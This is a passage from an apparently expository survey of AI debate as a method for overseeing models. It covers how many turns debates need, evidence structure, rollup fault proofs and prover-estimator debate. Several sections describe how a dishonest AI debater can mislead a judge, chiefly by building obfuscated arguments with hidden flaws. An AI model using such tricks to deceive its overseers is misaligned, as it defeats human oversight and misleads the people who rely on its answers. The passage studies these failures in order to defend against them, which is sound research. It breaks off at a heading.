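Kiwi, Lund and colleagues (1995), in *Alternation in Interaction*, draw a sharper distinction between how much the judge reads and how many turns the debaters take. Their judge uses randomness and reads only a constant number of bits of the debate, however long it is. With *k* speeches, this judge can decide exactly the questions at level *k* of the polynomial hierarchy, the same as a judge who reads everything. This works because the debaters write their speeches in an error-correcting code, which spreads any difference between two messages over many places, so a few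 random checks are likely to reveal it.

Drucker recounts in *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates* that when the number of turns may grow polynomially, a judge can decide any problem in PSPACE by reading only a constant number of bits of the debate. This doesn't contradict the lower limit of about log₂ *n*, because these judges may read the whole question, and only their reading of the debate is limited. If the polynomial hierarchy doesn't collapse, three speeches can still settle questions that two can't, even when the judge reads only a few bits of each speech.

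### What one critique requires

One pointed critique is enough when Alice can write out her reasoning in full, the judge can check any step by looking only at it and the few others it relies on, and Bob can find a bad step if there is one. Alice then has nothing useful to say in a rebuttal, because the judge has already settled the only point in dispute.

When the reasoning is too long to write out, Bob has no specific step to criticize. For the primes up to 2¹⁰⁰, the debaters then have to go back to halving, and for the protected accounts they need the rebuttal. The same problem can arise without a huge search. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out in their 2023 paper that a very capable AI may work something out quickly in a way that has no written form a person could check. An image model might tell two species of moth apart without being able to give a chain of reasons. Asking it to write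 down more doesn't help if what it writes isn't how it reached the answer.

One remedy they describe is to question separate copies of Alice that can't communicate. The copies have to give consistent answers about a line of reasoning that none of them writes out, which makes lying harder. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras include such questioning in their definition of cross-examination, so in their paper the term covers more than a written argument with one disputed step.

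Checking a single step can also fail if the step depends on something the judge can't see. Irving and colleagues note that two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever shows the coin. It can also fail if the judge can see the step but can't assess it without help. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras imagine an AI that reviews the research on caffeine and learning and has to leave out any study with a clear methodological flaw. If Bob disputes the exclusion of one study, people look only at that study. This works if the flaw is plain from the text Alice quotes. If people need an explanation of why an unusual way of assigning students to groups was harmless or harmful, the disputed step needs its own debate, and the other side's reply may change the verdict.

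Some faults aren't in any one step. The social-science agent of Li and colleagues might compute hundreds of subgroup statistics correctly and report only the most surprising. Every calculation in the paper would pass a check, because the fault is in what the agent left out. A critic could point to it only if the complete record of the agent's work were part of the argument. Similarly, two clauses of a contract may each be fine alone but contradict each other. Bob can still win with one critique if the rules let him point to two places at once.

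Small errors are harder to deal with because they can add up. Suppose a forecast multiplies a quantity by 1,000 estimated factors, and Alice makes each factor 0.1% too large. The result is about 2.7 times the correct value, yet a judge who can't detect errors below 1% would pass every step. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras exclude this problem by assuming that small changes in individual judgements have a limited effect on the result. The more sensitive the result, the more human judgements their method needs.

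The protocol also has to prevent Alice from choosing convenient outcomes when a step involves chance. If three in four people would call a study flawed, the judge couldn't call either "flawed" or "not flawed" a mistake, so Alice could write whichever suited her, and do the same at every later step. The debaters therefore draw each uncertain outcome using random numbers they both supply. This takes one round per step, so the single speech turns back into a long exchange.

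Finally, Bob may be unable to find the bad step even though Alice has written it down. If one gate among 1,048,576 is false and he can only guess, his chance of finding it is about one in a million. Repeated halving gives him the same chance, because he would have to guess the right half twenty times in a row. Both methods work for circuits because Bob can evaluate the gates himself and look for the first difference. There may be no such procedure for an argument in ordinary language, and both sides may be unable to find the flaw in an obfuscated argument.

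### The same choice in blockchain disputes

Engineers face a similar choice when they build rollups, systems that process transactions outside the Ethereum blockchain and post the results to it. Because computation on Ethereum itself is expensive, Ethereum accepts a result posted by one type, the optimistic rollup, unless someone challenges it within a set period. If someone does, a program on Ethereum acts as the judge.

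This setting is close to ideal for cross-examination. The transactions are public and the computation involves no randomness, so an honest challenger can rerun everything and find the first wrong step. The judge can check any individual step with certainty. The remaining burden is the work of writing things down.

In one design, the proposer posts a fingerprint of the system's state after every transaction, and the judge reruns only the disputed transaction. Arbitrum, one of the largest rollups, rejects this design in its documentation. A single result can cover hundreds or thousands of transactions, and the proposer would have to pay to post a fingerprint for each one even when nobody objected. The judge would also need to be able to rerun any transaction in full, which limits transaction size.

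Arbitrum instead repeatedly halves the disputed computation until the two sides disagree about only one instruction. Until then, the judge checks only the form of each move, such as whether the midpoint is in the right place. In the current version, many challengers can take part at once, and one honest participant is enough to secure the right result.

Optimism, another large rollup, moved from one method to the other. OP Labs' *CANNON CANNON CANNON* explains that its earlier design reran a whole transaction on Ethereum, while its replacement, Cannon, executes a single instruction there. This makes disputes longer. Optimism's *Fault proofs reference* gives a standard maximum depth of 73, with the two sides moving at alternate levels. The first 30 levels narrow the dispute to one block of transactions, and the rest narrow it to one instruction. Each side has up to 3.5 days on its clock and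 must put down a deposit with every move. In a dispute that goes to the full depth, the two sides' deposits total about 691 ether, Ethereum's currency.

Newer designs bring back the single challenge by letting the judge check larger steps. They use zero-knowledge proofs, which here are short cryptographic certificates that a stretch of computation was done correctly. The judge can verify them without repeating the work. Boundless' *Design Overview* describes Kailua, in which a proposer can post the state after every eighth block in a batch of 64. If someone posts a conflicting result, one proof covering at most eight blocks settles the first point where they differ. Succinct's *fault proof architecture* also replaces Optimism's halving with a single round.

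Posting more intermediate states makes each proof smaller, but it costs money even when there is no dispute. In *Best of Both Worlds?*, Teixeira gives the example of BOB, a rollup that uses Kailua and divides 21,600 blocks into 3,600 slices of six. An attacker could post many false results, each wrong in a different slice, and an honest participant might have to produce thousands of expensive proofs. Teixeira also argues that fewer turns don't make it safe to shorten the challenge period, because it has to allow for an attacker who needs to block only one crucial message from the honest side. Teixeira works on a rival system based on halving, but the point about the challenge period doesn't depend on which system is better.

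In August 2026, Arbitrum described plans to add zero-knowledge proofs to its system. Its main network would need a vote before adopting them. A valid proof and a special committee's approval would together confirm a result without the usual wait. If no proof arrived, the halving game would still be available.

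## How does the spread of evidence set the number of turns needed?

A single critique can settle a debate about a long computation if one side can write it all out first. Often a speech is too short for that, so the debaters have to present the evidence one piece at a time. The number of turns needed then depends on how many pieces matter and how they combine.

### One fact per turn

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, study this case with a model they call feature debate. It describes the world as a long list of features, each a number between 0 and 1. A question asks for the value of some function *f* of those features, which also lies between 0 and 1. The debate has four steps:

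1. Both debaters see every feature, and each gives an answer between 0 and 1.
2. They take turns revealing one feature each, so *N* rounds reveal 2*N* features.
3. The judge starts with correct probabilities for all the features, updates them on what the debaters reveal, and ends with an expected value for *f*.
4. The debater whose answer is closer to that value wins.

Debaters in this model don't lie about features, because the opponent would point out the lie and the judge can check one feature. The error of a debate is the distance between the winning answer and the truth.

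Kovařík and Carey prove that *N* rounds are enough for perfect debaters if the answer depends on at most *N* features. The two debaters reveal 2*N* features in those rounds, but a debater with a bad case will spend every turn on irrelevant ones, so the honest side has to be able to reveal every relevant feature by itself.

With *N* + 1 relevant features, the guarantee disappears completely. Suppose a machine runs only if all four of its parts work, and the judge knows that any given part works only 1% of the time. In fact, all four work. In a three-round debate, the honest side can show that three of them do, while the opponent doesn't have to prove anything and can simply describe irrelevant details, such as the paint. The judge still gives the fourth part a 1% chance of working, so the final estimate is 0.01 when the truth is 1. If working parts are rarer still, the error can get arbitrarily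 close to 1, and Kovařík and Carey construct a case in which it is exactly 1.

A machine with four such parts almost never runs, so this failure adds little to the average error. Kovařík and Carey use another example to show that the average error can be 1/2. In it, a lamp with three switches is on when an odd number of them are up. Each switch is equally likely to be up or down, and the judge can't see the lamp. In this case all three are up, so the lamp is on. Alice wants to show this to the judge, and Bob wants to stop her.

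| Rounds | Turns | What Alice has revealed | Judge's probability that the lamp is on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | nothing | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | one switch is up | 50% |
| 2 | 4 | two switches are up | 50% |
| 3 | 6 | three switches are up | 100% |

Knowing two switches gives the judge no more information than knowing none, because the third can still reverse the answer. In a two-round debate, Alice can't win even by telling the truth. If she correctly answers 1 and Bob answers 1/2, the judge's final estimate is 1/2, so Bob wins. Perfect debaters therefore both answer 1/2, which is wrong by 1/2 however the switches are set.

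This is a problem for experiments that shorten a debate to see whether the verdicts change. On questions like this one, debates of two and four turns would do equally badly, so an experimenter might conclude that length makes no difference, even though six turns would have settled every question.

The judge can also be confident and wrong. Suppose each of ten switches is down 99% of the time, but all ten happen to be up. At first the judge gives a 9% chance that the lamp is on. This rises to 92% after one switch is revealed, falls to 7% after two, and rises to 93% after three. Whoever speaks last wins, until the debate is long enough for one side to reveal everything. Kovařík and Carey therefore suggest checking how much the result depends on the order of speaking. In their model, the error is at least half the gap between the judge's final estimates under the two orders. The check can still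 miss errors. With three fair switches and two rounds, both orders end at 50%, so there is no gap even though the answer is wrong by 1/2.

### When a short debate is nearly right

Many everyday arguments are less fragile than the lamp. In deciding whether a used car is reliable, the service history and the mileage each count for something on their own. Kovařík and Carey model this as independent evidence, which means that once the true answer is fixed, one fact doesn't change the probability of another. The arguments then simply add up. Say that an argument has strength 1 if it doubles the odds in its favour, strength 2 if it doubles them twice, and so on. The judge starts at even odds, and each side uses its strongest arguments first. With invented strengths, the debate might go like this:

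| Round | Strength of the argument for | Strength of the argument against | Judge's probability that the car is reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 80% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 89% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 92% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 93% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 94% |

The full evidence supports 94%, and two rounds get within about five percentage points of it. The order of speaking makes no difference.

A short debate can give the wrong verdict even when the arguments are independent. Suppose the case for the car is one argument of strength 3, and the case against it is ten arguments of strength 1. The judge is at 80% after one round and 50% after three. The verdict turns against the car in the fourth round, and after ten the probability is below 1%. A short debate works when a few arguments account for most of the strength of the evidence, and it favours a side with one strong argument over a side with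 many weaker ones.

Kovařík and Carey point out that the judge can sometimes tell when to stop. If debaters present their strongest arguments first, no later argument can be stronger than the last one they gave. After three rounds of the debate in the table, the argument for the car is ahead by 3.5, and two more arguments against it can add at most 1 in total, so they can't change the result. When ten equal arguments remain, the judge can't stop early.

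The experiment with handwritten digits by Irving and colleagues gives some idea of where a simple real task falls. The classifier named the right digit 85.2% of the time when shown four pixels chosen by the debaters, and 88.9% when shown six, so the extra round removed a quarter of the errors. Without a debate, it was right 48.2% and 59.4% of the time. At least for this classifier, the pixels are more like facts about a car than like switches.

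A single fact can also be too large to reveal in one turn. In another version of feature debate, a debater reveals only one binary digit of one feature per turn. If each feature can affect the answer at most half as much as the one before it, either debater can keep the error small by revealing the important digits first. According to Kovařík and Carey's proof, the error is at most 19% of the largest possible difference between answers after 10 rounds, and at most 0.6% after 55.

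Other arguments serve only to use up the opponent's turns. Kovařík and Carey describe an unlikely problem with an equally unlikely fix. The judge has no reason to consider either until the dishonest side raises the problem, and then the honest side has to spend a turn on the fix. If raising a problem takes one turn and dispelling it takes two, the honest side has more problems left to answer after every round. A longer debate helps only once the dishonest side has no new problems to raise.

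### What a reply adds when the judge hears two arguments

The judge in a feature debate takes each fact at face value. A judge who also considers why a debater chose that fact can learn more from the same number of turns. Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) show this in *Debates and Decisions* with a question that has five aspects. Each aspect favours either Alice or Bob, and whoever has at least three should win. Alice and Bob know whom each aspect favours, but the judge doesn't and will hear only two arguments, each revealing one aspect that favours the speaker. The judge announces in advance which arguments will win, and Glazer and Rubinstein look for the rule that gives the fewest wrong verdicts across the 32 possible combinations.

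| Who speaks | Fewest mistakes | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Alice gives two arguments | 4 of 32 | 87.5% |
| Alice and Bob give one each at the same time | 5 of 32 | 84% |
| Alice gives one, then Bob replies with one | 3 of 32 | 91% |

Even with one speaker, the number of mistakes depends heavily on the judge's rule. If Alice wins by giving any two arguments, the judge makes ten mistakes, one for each way of having exactly two aspects in her favour. The best rule requires either two arguments from aspects 1, 2 and 3, or both 4 and 5. Alice can always meet it when three aspects are in her favour, but when only two are, she can meet it in just four of the ten cases.

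When Bob can reply, the best rule tells him which replies count:

| Alice argues | Bob wins only if he replies with |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

Suppose Alice argues aspect 2, and Bob replies with aspect 1. He would have used 3 or 5 if he could, so both must favour Alice. The judge now knows that three aspects favour her, although she showed only one. The rule picks the wrong winner in three cases. Alice wins when only 1 and 2 or only 3 and 4 favour her, and she loses when exactly 1, 3 and 5 do.

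In this model, adding an opponent who speaks at the same time as Alice leads to more mistakes than listening to her alone. Letting Bob choose his argument after hearing hers leads to fewer, but only by one case in 32, and it depends on a rule that few people would think of. Glazer and Rubinstein also consider a simpler rule for a debate about five cities, in which a speaker must answer evidence about a Far Eastern city with another Far Eastern city, and evidence about any other city with one from outside the region. This rule leads to seven mistakes, compared with four when one speaker can name two cities from the same group, so with rules this simple, allowing a reply adds mistakes.

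People seem to expect a reply to use a case similar to the one it answers. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 38 students to counter evidence that education had got worse in Bangkok, using one of four cities where it had improved. Half chose Manila, and no other city got more than 21%. A judge who thinks the same way would take a reply about Brussels as a hint that the evidence from Manila didn't support the debater's side.

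In *Natural Rules for Optimal Debates*, Chevaleyre and Maudet studied the single-speaker case with more aspects. With 21 aspects and three arguments, the best rule they found of the "three from the same group" kind was wrong in 21% of cases. They left debates with replies for later work, so it isn't clear whether a reply becomes more valuable as the evidence spreads out.

These results assume that each speech can only reveal one aspect that favours the speaker. Letting Alice make a broader claim helps more here than adding another turn. Glazer and Rubinstein mention that the mistakes vanish if Alice may list three aspects that she says favour her, and Bob wins if he can show that one of them doesn't. This debate has a single critique, and the judge sees evidence about at most one aspect. The mistakes also vanish if Alice may concede that an aspect favours Bob. She can then open by claiming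 or conceding any of the five aspects, which gives her ten possible openings, the same as the number of ways to choose three aspects out of five.

### When each step depends on the last

Broader claims don't help if the speaker doesn't know enough to make them. Communication complexity, the study of how much two parties must tell each other to compute something together, has a standard example called pointer chasing. Alice and Bob each have a directory with a million entries, and neither can see the other's. Each entry contains the number of an entry in the other directory. They start with the first entry in Alice's directory, follow it to an entry in Bob's, follow that one back to Alice's, and follow that one to a last entry in Bob's. They want to know the number in that last entry.

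Alice sends the number in her first entry, Bob sends the number he finds at that position in his directory, and Alice sends the next one. Bob can then read out the answer. A number up to a million takes 20 bits, so the three messages take 60 bits. If Bob has to send the first of the three messages, he doesn't know which of his million entries matters, so his message is almost useless unless it is very long. *Communication complexity of pointer chasing via the fixed-set lemma* (Viola, 2025) gives a short proof that the parties then need more than *n*/8 bits for directories with *n* entries if they don't use randomness, which is more than 125,000 bits in this case.

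Nisan and Wigderson (1993), in *Rounds in communication complexity revisited*, gave an explicit problem for which removing one of *k* rounds, each a single message, makes the communication exponentially larger even with random choices. *Gadgetless Lifting Beats Round Elimination* (Mao, Yang and Zhang, 2024) describes a method they also found for saving a message in pointer chasing. For a path of *k* steps, the parties start by exchanging about 10*n*/*k* randomly chosen entries. If the path runs through one of them, they can skip a step. Mao and colleagues prove that no method with *k* − 1 messages can do much better.

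Messages beyond the length of the path are of little or no help. In *Pointer Chasing with Unlimited Interaction*, Fischer, Oshman and colleagues (2025) prove that following the path one step at a time uses close to the least communication possible, even if the parties may send as many messages as they like. They also show that having one fewer message matters little once the path has more than about √*n* steps, or 1,000 steps for a million entries, because following the path then takes about as much communication as the shortcut. A similar result holds for AI agents that divide a body of facts among themselves. *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2025) proves that the amount they must communicate to answer a question with *k* dependent steps grows in proportion to *k*.

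The parties in pointer chasing both want the right answer and tell each other the truth, whereas debaters, as Chevaleyre and Maudet point out, try to manipulate whoever decides. But the number of turns depends more on what each party can see. If both debaters could see both directories, Alice could read out the whole path in one speech and Bob could dispute one entry. A chain of dependent steps forces a long exchange only if no single debater knows the whole chain. In experiments where both debaters can read a passage that the judge can't, neither has to wait for the other to reveal the next step.

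### What two models know between them

Debaters who know different things may therefore have more to say to each other. Young (2026), in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, goes further and argues that unless the two models know different things, debate has no advantage over reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a single model improves its answers by checking them against written principles.

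Young's model is geometric. Answers are points in a space with many dimensions, and each debater can produce only answers that lie along certain directions. The score of an answer measures how far it extends in one preferred direction. Let *K* be the best score that the stronger debater can reach alone, and let η measure how much of the preferred direction the other debater can add. The advantage of debate is then

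Δ = √(*K*² + η²) − *K*.

When *K* is 0.8, debate adds 0.006 to the score if η is 0.1, 0.025 if η is 0.2, and 0.2 if η is 0.6. Debate therefore helps very little when the difference in knowledge is small, and doubling a small difference roughly quadruples the gain. If both models can produce the same answers, η is 0 and debate adds nothing.

Young also derives a limit on the number of useful rounds. In each round, one model reveals a direction that the other lacks, which the other then adds to its own. If there are *m* such private directions, everything useful has been shared after at most *m* rounds. If a model withholds some of what it knows but always reveals directions that carry at least a fraction γ of the value they could, the number of rounds grows in proportion to *m*/γ. If it reveals nothing relevant, further rounds don't help. Young concludes that short debates should be enough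 for two fine-tuned versions of the same model, while models trained on different data might need longer ones.

The limit is correct, but debaters in this model never need that many rounds. Suppose a debater has two private directions, worth 0.3 and 0.4. It can reveal whichever direction is worth most, which is a mixture of the two worth √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, or all of η. One round is therefore always enough. Debaters would need *m* rounds only if they had to choose from a fixed list of directions and reveal one at a time, as they do with features.

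The formula also assumes that debate pools what the models know. In the example with η at 0.6, one model can score 0.8 alone, and the other can score 0.6 if they have no directions in common. A judge who picks the better of their answers gets 0.8. To score 1, someone must combine the two answers, and nobody in an ordinary debate has to do that. Young recognises part of this problem and studies a game in which both debaters benefit from a good joint answer but also get a bonus for arguing strategically. If the bonus is larger than the gain of 0.2 from combining their knowledge, they don't combine it. In ordinary debate, the two sides have no common interest.

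Another strong assumption is that scoring is linear, meaning each piece of knowledge adds a fixed amount to an answer's score, whatever else the answer contains. This rules out the machine that needs all four parts and the lamp with three switches, the cases where debate length mattered most. Young accepts that real principles contain thresholds and combined conditions, but defends the linear score as an approximation for answers close to a good one. To show that two models can achieve together what neither can alone, Young switches to a score equal to the smaller of two quantities, so that each model scores 0 without the other.

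Young's conclusion about identical models conflicts with the original proposal, in which Irving and colleagues recommend using copies of one model for both sides so that the debaters are equally capable. Their example is AlphaZero, which plays Go far better than any person. A novice can't tell whether a move it recommends is good. But a second copy can play the best reply, the first copy can answer that, and so on to the end of the game, when the novice only has to count the score. The novice learns something from every game even though both copies have exactly the same knowledge.

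The two accounts differ because Young assumes a judge who can already score any answer perfectly. Such a judge has nothing to learn from an argument, so debate can help only by producing an answer that one model couldn't have found. In the theory of perfect play, the judge has limited abilities, and the debaters' arguments make up for what the judge can't work out or see. Elasky and colleagues likewise found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Young's point still holds for a flaw that neither copy can recognise, because more turns won't reveal it.

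In the lamp example, both debaters can see all three switches, so neither has any private knowledge. By Young's measure, even one round would gain nothing, but the judge needs three rounds.

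## What happens when the honest side cannot find the flaw?

Lying is harder than refuting a lie only if the honest side can find the flaw in a false argument and show it to the judge without needing far more computing power than the liar. In the examples so far, it always could. Bob caught the false count of primes because he could count primes himself, and he found the wrong gate by evaluating the circuit. The results about perfect play assume that both sides have unlimited ability. With two real models of similar ability, the honest one may fail to find the flaw, because some false arguments take little work to write but an impossible amount of work to refute.

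### An honest side that only has to redo the work

In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed doubly-efficient debate, in which the honest debater gets only polynomial time but must be able to win against an opponent with unlimited time. The judge has to be much faster than either debater and may ask people for only a few judgements, however long the argument is.

The simplest version is cross-examination of a computation that Alice has written out. Some steps require human judgement, such as whether a study has a clear methodological flaw. For these, the debaters predict what a person would say, and the judge asks a real person only about the step in dispute. If the computation has *T* steps, the honest side's work grows in proportion to *T* log *T*, which for a million steps is roughly 20 times the work of doing the task once, ignoring constant factors. A more powerful liar gains nothing,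 because Bob can still find the error by redoing the computation.

After training, the two models still debate each question a user asks, but nobody consults a person. The user accepts Alice's answer unless Bob objects.

For steps with uncertain answers, the debaters draw the outcome at random. In the earlier example, where three in four people would call a study flawed, they proceed like this:

1. Alice states a probability for "flawed", which should be 0.75.
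2. Each side supplies a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's.
3. They add the numbers and drop any whole part, so 0.9 and 0.4 give 0.3.
4. If the result is at most 0.75, Alice records "flawed", and otherwise "not flawed".
5. If Bob thinks Alice's probability is wrong, he stops the debate. The judge then puts the question to many people and compares their answers with her figure.

If either side picks its number at random, the result is random too, so a dishonest debater can't steer it. The honest side wins at least three debates in five, and the judge can raise that rate by repeating the debate and accepting the majority result.

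The number of people the judge has to ask grows with the square of a sensitivity *K*, but not with the length of the computation. If people's answers to every question shifted by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer would shift by less than *K* points. With *K* = 1, the published protocol has the judge collect about 20 million answers to the one disputed question, enough to detect an error of a sixth of a percentage point. The constants are probably far from the smallest that would work, and a computer-checked version of the proof uses different ones. For comparison, by ordinary polling arithmetic, 300 people are enough to check a figure of 75% to within five points.

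The greater difficulty is that Alice has to write everything out. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that writes a large change to a program. In a doubly-efficient debate, the model would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer every plausible objection in advance. Alternatively, a second model could review the code, questioning one function, then one call inside it, then the documentation for that call, until a person only has to check which version of a library the company has installed. This is recursion, in which Alice splits a claim into subclaims and the debaters pursue only one of them. Alice writes much less, but Bob now has to know which subclaim to pursue.

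### A flaw that neither side can locate

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI looked for ways to get correct answers from experts when the evaluators are not experts (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, *Writeup*). The team then had people debate physics problems. Judges had to pass a critical reasoning test and get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that they would read carefully but still need the debaters' help.

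Dishonest debaters found many tricks, and the team changed the rules to stop them. For example, some debaters made an ambiguous statement and decided later what it had meant, so the team let the opponent question the debater's teammate about it, who hadn't seen the rest of the debate. But the team couldn't stop one trick, which Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* in 2020. A dishonest debater could often build an obfuscated argument, with a fatal error that was very hard for anyone to locate.

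The liar doesn't need to know where the error is either. The liar chooses a claim that has about a 50% chance of being true and that would support the false answer if true, then argues that the claim is true and that the answer follows from it. At least one of these two statements must be wrong, but neither debater knows which. The liar defends each statement in the same way, with new claims that are also about 50% likely.

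In formal logic, the method produces exactly one error. Suppose Alice wants to prove a false statement F, and picks a claim A that is as likely to be true as false. She asserts "A" and "A implies F". If A is false, the first assertion is wrong, and if A is true, the second is. To defend "A", she picks another such claim, B, and asserts "B implies A" and "(B implies A) implies A". If A is true, both are right. If A is false, exactly one is wrong, and which one depends on B. She splits "A implies F" the same way, using a claim C. She now has four assertions, exactly one of which is wrong, and each is equally likely to be the wrong one. Every further level doubles the number of assertions without adding an error.

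### One wrong step in 1,024

After ten levels, Alice's argument rests on 1,024 steps, one of which is wrong. Bob is certain the conclusion is false, perhaps because he solved the problem another way, but he doesn't know which step is wrong. The table shows his chance of exposing the error.

| What Bob can do | Chance that the judge sees the wrong step |
|---|---|
| Make a single critique of one step | 0.1% |
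| Choose one half of the argument, then half of that, ten times | 0.1% |
| Criticise 10 different steps | 1% |
| Criticise 100 different steps | 10% |
| Criticise 512 different steps | 50% |

If Bob cannot find the flaw, his single critique will almost always attack a correct step. Halving does no better, as with the one false gate in a large circuit. A rebuttal doesn't help either, because Alice will defend the step Bob attacked, and her defence will nearly always be true.

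Each separate critique helps, but Bob's chance of exposing the error grows only in proportion to their number. For him to have an even chance, the judge must check half the argument. Barnes and Christiano point out that anyone who can make that many checks doesn't need a complicated debate. The debaters could write out their arguments in full, and a model trained to imitate a human checker could check every step.

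The judge can't always believe Bob when he says that one of the steps is wrong but he can't tell which, because he could say the same thing if he were lying and all 1,024 steps of Alice's argument were correct. Every long argument would then lose. But if the judge never believes him, every obfuscated argument wins.

The judge learns little from checking steps at random. Suppose the judge starts with a 50% probability that there is a hidden error. Checking one step and finding it correct lowers that to 49.98%. After 100 correct steps it is still 47%, and after 512 it is 33%. To get it below 5%, the judge has to check about 970 of the 1,024 steps.

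### Can the judge spot an obfuscated argument some other way?

Sometimes the judge can recognize a dishonest argument from its subject, even if the honest side can't find the flaw. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit product of two primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody has found its factors. A liar could claim that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. To say which claim is wrong, the honest side would have to factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this would fool a judge for long, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is far harder than checking the test, so a failure to find a factor proves very little.

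They saw no such difference in the physics debates, where sound arguments were also long and easy to break. In each of the two honest arguments they show, the debaters had already made around 30 claims with less than half of the reasoning written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater on it. If a judge is 99% sure of each of 30 claims, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 30 are right is 74%.

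Bob can be sure the conclusion is wrong without being able to find the mistake, because experts often know things from experience. A physicist who has solved hundreds of problems may see immediately that an iceberg can't speed up in a certain situation, and still fail to find the mistake in an argument broken into small steps for a layperson. Barnes and Christiano think experts can be justifiably 90% confident in far more answers than they can support with an argument a layperson could check. The honest side can also try to convince the judge that its opponent would have found a flaw if there were one, but its reasons for believing this may also come from experience it can't put into words.

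Obfuscated arguments remove much of the apparent advantage of long debates. With perfect players, a debate with polynomially many turns can settle any question in PSPACE. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, the class of questions that a fast judge who can toss coins can settle after reading one written argument. The extra turns then no longer let the judge rely on conclusions that one full written argument couldn't establish.

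They make an exception for robust arguments, which fail only if many steps are wrong. If a false conclusion requires 300 of 1,024 steps to be wrong, a critic who picks a step at random has a 29% chance of exposing an error.

### Prover-estimator debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists a solution to obfuscated arguments and good human input among the things debate needs before it can support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. Prover-estimator debate, from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, is an attempt to solve the problem of obfuscated arguments. Bob only has to say how likely each subclaim is, rather than find the flaw, and Alice then has to show that he is wrong.

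1. Alice answers yes or no, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. A computer draws yes or no with that probability, and Alice gets a small reward if the draw matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be right or wrong together.
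4. The computer draws answers to the subclaims from Bob's probabilities and works out what they imply for the larger claim. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier figure in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat until she reaches one simple enough for a person to judge.
6. A person judges that subclaim. Alice gains or loses the difference between the verdict and Bob's probability, depending on whether she named the right direction.

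Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses. The reward in step 6 counts in full, and earlier ones count for less.

For example, suppose a debate has one split, the claim is true only if both of its subclaims are, and Alice has answered yes. The reward in step 1 is worth up to 0.25, and step 4 is weighted by half. The table gives Alice's average gains.

| Case | Step 1 | Step 4 | Step 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
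| The claim is true, and Bob says so | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| The claim is true, but Bob gives it 20% and each subclaim 60% | 0.05 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| The claim is true, but Bob gives it 20% and then accepts both subclaims | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.45 |
| One subclaim is false, nobody knows which, and Bob is honest | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, Bob keeps his story consistent by saying that one subclaim or the other is probably wrong. Alice picks either one and says 60% is too low, and the person confirms that the subclaim is true. In the third row, Bob contradicts himself and is penalized for it in step 4. He loses the same amount either way, and would have done better to tell the truth.

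The last row shows an obfuscated argument. Bob knows the claim is false and gives it 0%. He says exactly one of the two subclaims is wrong and gives each a 50% probability. Alice can't tell which is wrong either, so she can't predict whether 50% is too high or too low for each subclaim, and on average she gains nothing. In an ordinary debate, where Bob has to pick a subclaim to attack, she would have won half the time.

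With ten levels and 1,024 steps, Bob's probability for the part in dispute rises from 0% to 50%, 75%, 87.5% and so on to 99.9% for the last single step. Alice can say that 99.9% is too low. She will usually be right and gain 0.001, but one time in 1,024 she will be wrong and lose 0.999, so her average gain is again zero.

Similarly, in the code example, a reviewer who can't find a bug can often tell where bugs are likely and ask for tests. Alice then needs enough tests that the case for her code doesn't depend on any single one.

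### Why the debate can't stop at Bob's estimates

Bob's probabilities look like a single critique that covers every subclaim at once. But if the debate ended there, he could consistently doubt everything without penalty. He has to be careful because Alice can take any of his estimates down to a level where a person gives a verdict. The further levels keep the critic honest, which wasn't their purpose in the debate about primes.

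The number of levels depends on how far the claim is from something a person can judge. If people can judge the first set of subclaims, one split is enough. With repeated halving, a computation of a million steps needs about 20 levels. Each level needs a speech from Alice and a reply from Bob.

The reward for an honest answer shrinks with each extra level of splitting, at a rate that depends on a stability parameter ρ. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the larger claim has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. With *d* levels of splitting, an honest Alice earns at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on average.

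Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of the published studies support. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. Suppose each study has a 5% chance of being wrong. In the worst case the errors coincide, so 20% of the time a quarter of the supporting studies are wrong, and the rest of the time none are. The conclusion is then wrong 20% of the time, which is 4 times 5%. If the conclusion needed every one of 20 studies to be right, ρ would be 20, and the conclusion could be wrong every time even though each study still had only a 5% chance of being wrong.

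ρ is 2 for a claim that needs both of its subclaims, and 1.5 for a claim supported by three true subclaims, any two of which would be enough. After ten levels, an honest Alice earns 1/2,048 with the first kind of argument and about 1/86 with the second. A liar earns roughly nothing either way, so the more stable argument gives a much clearer training signal.

### What happens to a fragile argument

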